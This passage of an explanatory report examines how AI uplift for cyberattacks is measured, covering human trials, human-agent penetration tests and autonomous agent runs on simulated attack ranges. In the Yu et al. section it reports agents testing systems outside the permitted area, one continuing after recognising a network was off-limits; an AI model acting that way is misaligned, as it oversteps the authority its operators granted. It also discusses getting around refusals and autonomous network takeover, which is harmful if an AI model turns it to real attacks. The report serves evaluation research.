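If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true uplift. This interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual level. The data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage from using AI to a gain of nearly 40 points. The interval for the ratio is also wide, from about 0.9 to 2.6.

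The RAND trial was close to this example in size. If half of its 157 participants had been novices, about 39 novices would have had AI and about 39 would have worked without it. The interval around the novices' 18-point gain would have run from roughly −3 to 39 points. Comparing novices with technical participants is harder because both gains are uncertain. With groups of that size, the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would have had a margin of error of about 30 points either way. The trial therefore offers only weak evidence that novices benefit more, though Basque and colleagues found the same pattern in a different task.

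Picking out the largest of several results also risks mistaking chance for an effect. Three chains and two skill levels give six estimates of completion. If AI had no effect and the six estimates were independent, there would be about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. Researchers can name one main result in advance, or require stronger evidence when they test several.

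### How many people a trial needs

In the invented example, suppose the true success rates really are 50% and 32.5%. A trial with 40 people in each group would still miss the effect almost two times out of three. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which they call 80% power. The number needed in each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.325 × 0.675) / 0.175² ≈ 120

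The 1.96 comes from the 95% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.175 is the difference the researchers want to detect. The formula squares this difference, so halving it makes the required number about four times as large.

| Success without and with AI | Gain in percentage points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 35% | 5 | about 1,370 |
| 30% and 40% | 10 | about 350 |
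| 30% and 50% | 20 | about 90 |
| 30% and 70% | 40 | about 20 |

The uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews, most of them outside cybersecurity, ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial with 55 people in each group and a 30% success rate without AI can reliably detect only gains of about 26 percentage points or more. Many studies of this size would miss a 10-point gain, even though 10 more successful attackers per hundred could matter a great deal.

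Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by pairing participants of similar skill, giving each person several tasks, or recording partial progress. They should choose these methods in advance.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no uplift"

A trial may find no significant gain because the model doesn't help or because the trial is too small. The interval helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a gain of 10 points would worry a developer. An interval of −4 to 39 doesn't rule out a gain that large. If a trial had 1,000 people in each group and about a third of each group succeeded, the interval would be about −4 to 4, which would give the developer good reason to think the gain was smaller than 10 points.

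*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that researchers say what their trial is and is not large enough to show. If a developer reports only that a model "did not provide significant uplift", readers can't judge the result, because almost any model could get it in a small enough trial.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and rejects formal statistical tests for uplift studies. After trying out their procedure on volunteers, the researchers concluded that a study should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, and argued that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies.

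Observing how people use a model helps explain a result. RAND's finding about the first questions, for example, is more informative than the overall completion rate. But under developers' safety rules, some decisions depend on how much a model helps attackers, and observation alone can't show whether people would have succeeded without it. A developer making such a decision still needs a comparison group and an estimate of the result's uncertainty.

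### A small trial with a large effect

A small trial can be enough to detect a large effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They recruited 40 participants and paired them mainly by experience. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours and their own copy of the same practice network.

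| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with findings on internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Participants who tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

With AI, 65% of participants had findings on internal systems, compared with 15% without it, a difference of 50 points and a ratio of 4.3. The simple formula, which ignores the pairing, gives a confidence interval of about 24 to 76 points, which is wide but well above zero. A trial would need only about 11 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

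In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI got the higher score. If AI made no difference, either person in a pair would be equally likely to score higher, and a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur in about one in 2,500 trials. The difference remained significant after Yu and colleagues adjusted for having tested more than one measure.

Scores varied widely between participants. The highest score, 158, went to someone without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. Experts who checked the reports rejected 25.5% of the AI group's findings, compared with about 19% of the other group's. If the researchers had counted every finding participants claimed, they would have overstated the benefit of AI.

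The effect was much clearer than in the RAND trial, but the two trials differed in several ways. Yu and colleagues used an agent that could run commands, and they chose a model that rarely refused this kind of work. All 40 of their participants gained a first foothold in the network, so they were probably more capable than RAND's novices. They could also earn points for many separate findings, whereas RAND's participants had to finish a whole chain to count as successful. Nobody can tell from these two trials how much each difference mattered.

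Meta's experts and those studied by Basque and colleagues gained little from AI. Yu and colleagues' result suggests this may no longer be true for experienced people who have a newer model and an agent. Their trial used only one practice network and one combination of model and agent, so other researchers would need to repeat it elsewhere before generalising.

### What can distort a trial

#### Participants who are new to AI

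One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial with beginners could therefore underestimate how much the model would help practised users. If one group happened to contain more practised users than the other, the comparison would be unfair.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week trial of standard laboratory skills with 153 participants. They gave every participant four hours of training in using language models before randomly assigning them to groups, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups.

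Training participants also changes what a trial measures. A trial with untrained people measures how much the model helps them today, but a developer about to release a model may want to know how much it will help them after a year or two of practice. Another researcher complained to Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse the two.

#### Low motivation and expectations

*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can dramatically affect how well people perform. Yu and colleagues paid each participant 1,000 yuan (about $150) for completing the study, so participants had no financial reason to try harder on a difficult step. A real attacker might expect a large payment and be willing to work for weeks.

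Low motivation can bias the result in either direction. The trial will underestimate uplift if people give up before they reach the steps where a model would help, but it will overestimate how much the model would help a determined attacker if the model mainly keeps bored volunteers going. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may have motivated novices to continue.

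Participants also know whether they have a chatbot, unlike patients in a drug trial, who may not know whether their pill is real. People who expect AI to help may try harder, while those without it may feel they have no chance. Researchers can still hide who was in which group from the people who grade the work.

#### Near-zero success on hard tasks

A trial can reveal little about uplift if almost everybody fails. To detect a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group. RAND had this problem with its harder chains.

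In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with an interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The simple formula for the difference between the two rates gives an interval of roughly −9 to 6 percentage points. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large increase in the share of novices who finished in eight weeks, but it can't show whether AI doubled a small chance of success.

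The results for partial progress were more informative. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had registered beforehand.

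Evaluators who look only at whether participants complete an attack can miss a warning sign. If all the novices without AI stop at the second of ten steps and many with AI reach the ninth, those who reach the ninth have still not carried out the attack, but a slightly better model might get them to the end.

#### AI use in the comparison group

Participants in the comparison group, who are not given AI, can usually get its help elsewhere. They may use a public chatbot at home, see AI-written answers in a search engine, or hear about a solution from someone in the other group. This makes the two groups more alike, so uplift looks smaller than it is.

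Hong and colleagues provided laptops that blocked language models and messaging services. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group said they had occasionally used AI for the study, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Some researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they would offer an "amnesty", which lets participants admit to cheating without penalty so that their data can be excluded.

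#### Refusals

A refusal takes up time even if the participant eventually gets an answer. The RAND participants who needed several follow-ups had less of their eight hours left for the challenge. Hong and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using models without the filters developers add to block dangerous requests.

Researchers should record how many requests each model refused and how long participants spent trying to get around the refusals, so that readers don't mistake a model's refusals for a lack of skill. They also need the developer to keep the same version of the model available until the trial ends, since an update could change how often the model refuses.

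#### Models that are out of date before publication

A trial with people takes months to run and analyse. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and its results appeared four months later. By June, the retest by Sperisen and colleagues had already shown that newer agents could do far better on the same challenges.

Researchers need new participants each time they repeat a trial with a newly released model, because the earlier participants have already seen the challenges. The new participants may also be more used to AI, so a higher success rate would not necessarily mean that the new model is better.

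Running each new model on the old challenges, as in RAND's retest, costs much less than another trial with people. But researchers would need another trial to find out how much the agents of 2026 help people. It would probably need harder challenges, since a comparison is of little use if everyone with AI finishes.

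## Tests of people and AI agents working together

A person who uses a chatbot has to carry out every step of an attack. With an agent, the person might direct the work throughout or type one sentence and wait, and the test score could be the same either way. An agent that needs only one sentence of instruction would be far more useful to a beginner.

Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 159 had used language models for it in the past year. Of those 159, 87% said the work still required some human intervention. Sixty of the 159 mainly gave the model a goal and let it plan the steps, and 46 of these 60 still had to step in.

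### What evaluators need to record

Evaluators can judge how much a person contributed if they record who chose each step, how often the person intervened, what skill the interventions needed, and how much human time each success took.

The person who carries out a step may not have chosen it. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 competitors in a 24-hour university contest who could use a chat assistant. Beforehand, most said they preferred to understand commands fully before running them. During the contest, competitors typically returned a command's output 23 seconds after the assistant suggested the command, and they rejected less than 1% of suggestions. An expert who read some of the logs thought they were simply passing messages between the model and the computer. An evaluator who recorded only who typed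 the commands would credit the competitors with decisions the model made.

Evaluators can overlook choices that a person made before the agent started. For example, an evaluator who names the target has already done part of the attacker's work. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that agents did worse when they had to search a whole web domain than when someone gave them a specific target. In the real operations that Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes, AI did much of the execution, but people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

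Yu and colleagues counted interventions by reviewing the logs and screen recordings of the 20 participants in their trial who had AI. Two experts labelled each intervention independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 1,131 interventions, with a median of 44 per person and a range from 8 to 182.

| Type of intervention | What the person does | Share of interventions |
|---|---|---|
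| Steer | Chooses or changes a target, method or next step | 48% |
| Constrain | Limits or stops the agent's actions | 21% |
| Inform | Gives the agent information | 17% |
| Approve | Accepts what the agent proposes | 17% |
| Check | Asks for an explanation, an update or verification | 13% |
| Correct | Points out an error | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some interventions had several purposes. In 54% of cases, the agent had paused to wait for an answer. In the rest, the person stepped in unprompted, which may take more attention and judgement.

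A participant's approval can be hard to interpret. In one case, the agent suggested testing a network outside the permitted area, and the participant selected that option. The agent treated the choice as permission and continued even after recognising that the original rules did not cover the network. The log records a human decision, but the agent proposed it, and the participant may not have noticed that the network was off limits.

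These labels describe what an intervention was for, so evaluators need to rate separately how much skill it took. One participant thought, from experience, that an attack step was taking too long and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the fault and then took full control of the machine. A beginner might not have noticed the problem. Restarting a frozen program also counts as one intervention, but almost anyone could do it.

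Human time can be a small part of the total. Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign, as mbgsec (2025) reproduces it, lists one to four hours of work by the model and two to ten minutes by a person for one stretch of an attack. To calculate human time per success, evaluators should include the time people spent on failed attempts. Suppose, in an invented example, that a person spends 6 minutes supervising each of 20 attempts and 4 succeed:

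20 × 6 / 4 = 30 minutes of human time per success

Counting only the successful attempts would give 6 minutes. If the person also spends an hour checking the agent's claims, the figure rises to 45 minutes. Checking can take a lot of time. In Yu and colleagues' trial, reviewers had to examine 411 claimed findings from the group with AI and only 139 from the group without it. Irregular warns that its figures for cost per success leave out the pay of anyone working with the agent.

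### RAND's retest with agents

For RAND's retest, published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Given simple prompts, Claude Code solved every challenge from the human trial, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

People stepped in only to get past processes that had stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. They acknowledge that some non-technical people may find the installation daunting, though a chatbot can help with that. Nobody observed beginners doing any of this in the retest, so some might get stuck where a researcher would not.

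RAND changed both the models and the way of using them, which left two of the four combinations untested.

| How the model worked | Models of 2025 | Models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As a chatbot for a participant | RAND's trial | Not tested by RAND |
| As an agent with minimal supervision | Not tested by RAND | RAND's retest |

The retest also replaced the trial's participants with researchers and had no random assignment, so nobody can say which change caused the improvement. Researchers could separate the causes by randomly assigning novices to use the same new model either as a chatbot or as an agent.

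Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. They warn that attackers could likewise build on an earlier break-in if defenders don't fully clean up after it. In tests, a later model can look faster and cheaper than it is if evaluators don't restore the target before each attempt.

### How supporting software changes a score

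The Incalmo toolkit shows how much difference software can make. In 2025, Anthropic reported tests of six models on ten simulated networks, each with 25 to 50 machines. After a prompt introduced the toolkit, the scenario and the goal, the models carried out the attacks without human help.

| Result across the six models | Without Incalmo | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Networks fully compromised | 0 | 5 |
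| Networks partly compromised | Almost none: one model copied a single file | 4 |

An evaluator who had tested the models only without the Incalmo toolkit would have concluded that they could not carry out such attacks. But the researchers had built some of its tools with these scenarios in mind, and the networks had no active defences. Anthropic says attackers would need to add new tools to threaten real networks.

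The toolkit also contains human expertise, which its builders supplied before the test began. A log of the attack would record no human interventions, even though people had helped a great deal. This hardly matters for a beginner who can download a finished toolkit, but the score overstates what the model offers a beginner who would have to build one.

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the research, makes a cleaner comparison because it uses one model, Claude Sonnet 4, for both conditions. An attack counted as successful if it captured at least one important machine or piece of data. The model succeeded on 37 of 40 networks with the toolkit, compared with 3 of 40 for the best of the other systems tested. Smaller models with the toolkit also succeeded on most of the networks.

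Agent programs other than Incalmo don't always make up for a weak model. When Tang and colleagues ran four agent programs on the 17 challenges from their contest, the strongest model solved between 3 and 12, depending on the program, while the weakest never solved more than 3. Incalmo may help small models more because it handles most of the execution.

The advantage of a toolkit can shrink as models improve. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes a later finding from Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks using only standard open-source tools instead of the special toolkit. The effect of the software therefore depends on the model, so dividing RAND's improvement into a fixed share for each would require testing the missing combinations.

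### The NeuroGrid competition

In November 2025, Hack The Box held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges for 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams. It published the results in March 2026. Press accounts differed on who had benefited. Help Net Security reported that the advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams, while the headline of SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) suggested the opposite.

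Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, which measures success and speed separately, provides a basis for both accounts.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

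To compare solve rates, Hack The Box divided the share of AI teams that solved each challenge by the share of human-only teams that did, then averaged the ratios across challenges. A challenge solved by 3% of AI teams and 1% of human-only teams would therefore count as much as one solved by 60% and 20%.

With this measure, the AI teams' advantage unavoidably narrows somewhat among the best teams. If 60% of the best human teams solve a challenge, the ratio can't exceed 1.67, even if every AI team solves it. The ratio can also grow while the difference in success rates shrinks. On the very easy challenges, 42.6% of AI teams succeeded on average, compared with 19.1% of human teams, a gap of 23.5 percentage points and a ratio of 2.2. On the easy challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, so the gap was smaller (14.2 points) but the ratio was larger (3.4).

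Hack The Box measured speed as the median time among teams that solved each challenge. As with the speed figures from RAND's trial, AI can make its group look slower by helping weak teams finish, slowly, challenges they would otherwise have failed. This may partly explain why Hack The Box said in its press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, though it also said these teams often got stuck in unproductive loops. SecurityBrief based its headline on the slower times, but reported in the article that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges.

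The press release also described the speed figures as up to 4.1 times more "output", but solving a challenge four times as fast does not mean solving four times as many. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

#### Who chose to use AI

Neither measure shows how much AI helped weak or strong teams, because the teams chose whether to use it. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reported that 17 of the top 25 teams at a later Hack The Box event had agents, although only 54 teams in the whole contest had registered any. If strong teams were also more likely to bring agents to NeuroGrid, some of the apparent benefit of AI came from the skill of the people on them.

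The labels "weak" and "strong" are also unreliable measures of skill, because Hack The Box sorted teams by their final ranking, which AI use affects. A team of beginners with an excellent agent could end up among the elite. A fair comparison would have to measure skill before the contest, as Yu and colleagues did. The elite figures may also depend on very few teams. If Hack The Box ranked the two groups separately, the top 5% consisted of 6 AI teams and about 48 human teams.

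The AI teams' results also don't show how much people helped. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an entry that finished fifth. 0ca, who operated it, calls the human role "purely supervisory", which meant starting the agents, watching for them to stop and encouraging them to try something new. But 0ca also lists five challenges solved in a more interactive "human-in-the-loop" phase, and decided which models to pay for and when. The entry solved some of the hard challenges only on the last day, when 0ca first tried a different agent and model. Another team could have intervened far more or far less and still have counted as an AI team.

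### When human help changes the result

In the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, one company's agent solved 12 of the 17 challenges by itself, enough for second place among the human teams. Its developers then returned to the other five, with a person watching the agent and helping when needed. They solved two more, raising the score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, which would have put the agent first.

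In one of those two, a person with relevant experience intervened three times. The agent was trying to run a program that needed a screen, which its environment lacked, so the person told it to study the code instead. The person also supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted the agent to look at more of the code. Choosing a better approach took more security knowledge than supplying the file, which took little.

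The two extra solves are weak evidence about human help in general. The developers worked only on challenges the agent had already failed, and they didn't rerun the agent without help for comparison. Agents' results can vary between runs, and Irregular found several challenges that agents solved in 30% to 60% of runs. The agent in this test had already failed each of its five challenges up to three times, but an agent with a 30% chance of success per run would fail three times in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

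Yu and colleagues also ran their agent alone, with the same model, target and time limit as the participants. It scored 76, above the average of about 66 for people with AI, but it found nothing on the internal systems, which 13 of those 20 people reached. The agent kept working on one web application. A participant whose agent had stalled on the same application sent it to a different one and got inside the network. The agent ran alone only once, so another run might have gone differently.

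Some useful interventions took persistence more than expertise. When the model reported that it had exhausted the available routes, one participant asked it to explore more widely, and it eventually reached the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar report and stopped. A novice could have made the same request, although an expert might be better at judging when it was worth the time.

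Participants who intervened more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70. This doesn't show that intervening caused the higher scores, because people have more to direct when the agent is making progress. The number of interventions alone is a poor predictor of an individual's score. One participant scored 135 with 83 interventions, and another scored 126 with 27. Most interventions (65%) left the agent on the path it was already following.

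People's experience with AI may matter as well as their knowledge of security. In the university contest, participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. Among people with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% achieved medium to high scores. However, the groups were small, and Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges people had already solved with AI. The more experienced participants may therefore have done better partly because they had more practice at security challenges.

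## Tests of agents working alone

When an agent works alone, its score depends on the target that evaluators build, the starting position they choose and how long they let it run, but not on anyone's skill with chatbots. Some tests are single puzzles, while others require the agent to go from reconnaissance to control of a whole network.

| Test | What the agent receives | What counts as success | What is missing |
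|---|---|---|---|
| CTF | One practice system with a known flaw | Retrieving the flag | Choosing targets and linking phases |
| CyberLayer | An imitation terminal on a simulated network | Reaching another machine, with a count of the actions | Real programs that could contain unknown flaws |
| CyScenarioBench | An invented organisation and an objective | Completing the scenario | Real employees, and several agents working together |
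| The Last Ones | Access to a weakly defended practice network | Full takeover, with credit for each of 32 steps | Defenders and security tools |
| Zero Energy | Access to a well-protected practice network | Administrator control of the research systems | People who respond to alarms |
| FrontierCyber | Current software or hardware and an objective | A result that testers can verify | A whole operation |

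### Single challenges

The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its CTFs into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert challenges.

Even an expert challenge is a single puzzle, while a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines, and one mistake can end it. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of ten linked steps and can't recover from a failure. If the failures are independent, it completes all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again will do much better, so tests of whole operations measure planning and recovery as well as technical skill.

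### CyberLayer and CyScenarioBench

On CyberLayer, MITRE's researchers counted how many actions each model needed to reach another machine. The count can distinguish two models that both succeed, and each extra command takes time and gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. But a run that never reaches the second machine has no count, so a model that gets there once in ten runs, after 8 actions, would look better by this measure than one that gets there every time after 12. Evaluators need to report the success rate as well.

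CyScenarioBench also requires the agent to choose between routes. Irregular starts from an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what an attacker needs before each step. The company can then use a single task to test whether the agent has a particular skill, one branch of the tree to test whether it can carry out steps in order, or a full campaign with several possible routes to test whether it can change course after a bad choice.

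The invented organisations have internal websites, old systems and security tools that respond to what the agent does. Irregular records how each attempt went wrong, for example when an agent followed a route that led nowhere or lost track of what it had already done. The company acknowledges that its measures of how errors build up over a long run are still crude.

In Irregular's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed 9 of the 10 long scenarios at least once. Because there are only 10 scenarios, a model that goes from never solving one to always solving it raises its average by ten percentage points.

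### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks, and AISI estimates an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI gives the agent access to the network and instructs it to attack.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

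The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial equipment, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack that equipment. Evaluators need to check where a run stopped before drawing conclusions from the name of the test.

Models that anyone can download were some months behind. GLM-5.2 got as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. This matters because a developer can't cut off users who run a model on their own computers.

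### Partial credit by steps

AISI counted the steps each model completed, which showed that models were improving even though none before Mythos Preview achieved a complete takeover. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each with a budget of 10 million tokens. The average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

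However, steps differ in difficulty, so a score based on steps can make an agent look closer to finishing than it is. The best single run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps represented about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) that the researchers then estimated an expert would need.

The expert hours are uncertain too. AISI has estimated both 14 and 20 hours for the same range. Evaluators could time several experts on the range, though this would cost far more than running a model again.

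An average can also hide how much the runs varied. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its ten attempts in April. Three of these completed all 32 steps and took over the whole network, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. A reader who saw only the average might wrongly think the agent usually stopped about two-thirds of the way through.

To give partial credit, evaluators also need to know the route an attack will take. They can list the steps of an attack they planned themselves, but an agent that finds an unexpected shortcut may reach the goal without completing all of them. If a range has no planned route, evaluators have to identify useful milestones in advance or record only whether the agent succeeded.

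### Why scores rise with the token budget

A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. An agent usually rereads the history of its earlier work each time it chooses a command, so token use grows quickly. With 100,000 tokens of history, 100 commands use about 10 million tokens.

With a larger token budget, an agent can explore more of the network, recover from more errors and return to routes it had abandoned. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. That gain was about three-quarters of the gain from 18 months of new models, and an attacker needs no technical skill to buy more tokens.

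McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out. They compared the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and converted the difference into a gain per tenfold increase:

Gain = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of challenges with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million. The gain is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treated a gain below 1 point as a sign that the score had levelled off.

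On AISI's 71 CTFs, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, appeared to have reached the limit of its ability at a low score, while the newest, the later version of Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high one. In April, AISI had expected the first version of Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

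A small token budget can hide progress between models, because newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of budgets and compare models at the same budgets. Scores from the low to the high end of the range show what attackers could do, from those with little money to well-funded groups.

Developers charge different prices per token, so models given equal token budgets can cost different amounts to run. According to The Decoder, the security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview and found that an agent running OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.5 for longer often did as well or better for less money. An evaluator worried about what attackers can afford should also compare models at the same cost.

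### Repeated attempts

Because agents' results vary between runs, a success rate from a few attempts is only an estimate. An agent that succeeds in three of ten attempts might easily succeed in one or five of the next ten.

The simple formula for a 95% interval works badly with so few attempts. After ten successes in ten, for example, it gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this by shifting the estimate towards 50% and widening the margin. For 3 successes in 10, the calculation is:

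Centre: (3 + 1.92) / (10 + 3.84) ≈ 0.356

Margin: 1.96 × √(10 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.96) / (10 + 3.84) ≈ 0.248

Interval: 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%

For the later version's 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 31% to 83%. The two intervals overlap substantially. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, given nine successes in twenty attempts overall. The success rates on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence that the later version was better. Its three successes on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, add to that evidence.

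An attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%

The true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be from about 44% to 99%. Researchers who report only whether an agent ever succeeded can make an unreliable agent look dependable, especially if they don't say how many attempts it made.

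McFadyen and colleagues use a stricter rule, which counts a challenge as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. This excludes most lucky successes, but also some challenges that a persistent attacker would probably solve.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in five | Chance of at least two successes in five |
|---|---|---|
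| 10% | 41% | 8% |
| 30% | 83% | 47% |
| 60% | 99% | 91% |

By their rule, newer models solved more of AISI's CTFs than older models did. They also succeeded more consistently on the challenges they could solve, and improved most on the harder challenges.

Real attempts may not be independent. After a failed attack, defenders may fix the weakness or block the attacker, which lowers the chance of success next time. An average success rate of 30% across ten networks could also mean that an agent always breaks into three of them and never into the other seven. More attempts against those seven would then also fail. Evaluators can detect this by reporting results for each target separately.

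### Zero Energy

AISI planned the route through The Last Ones and left weaknesses along it. Its next major result came from Zero Energy, a range without a planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes it as the institute's hardest range so far.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The network has separate sections for offices, network management and research, and its machines have automated protection. The agent started with network access but no login details, and was told only to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research section.

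| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That run made the headlines, but the median run took almost three times as long.

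Twelve successes out of twelve give a Wilson interval of about 76% to 100%. The interval estimates how often the model would succeed if AISI ran it again on Zero Energy. It can't show how the model would do on other company networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one.

The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges. The models had to do some original research because there was no planted route to find. This is much stronger evidence of independent problem-solving than successfully exploiting a prepared sequence of flaws.

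Token and time limits affected these results too. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped each run at 50 million, the limit for its harder CTFs, at least half of the model's successes would have become failures. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures. AISI acknowledges in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more tokens, more time or different prompts.

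#### A mistake in the range

A misconfigured router gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold.

The result is therefore good evidence that the models could extend their access once they had a foothold, but weak evidence that they could have gained one from outside. The mistake probably affected the comparison between models less, if all three had the same access. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version to find out which part of the attack an agent can do.

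A mistake can also make a test too hard. If a necessary service has stopped working, even an expert will fail. Evaluators can check for both problems by having people attempt the range first and by reading the records of surprising successes and failures.

#### Missing defenders and safeguards

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to investigate alarms or shut the attacker out. The Last Ones had neither. An agent that faces no consequences for setting off alarms can try one noisy approach after another until something works.

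Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with a 5% chance of alerting a security team that immediately stops the attack. If the chances are independent, only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would finish (0.95³²). With a 1% chance per step, about 72% would finish. A score from an undefended range can't show which detection rate is more realistic.

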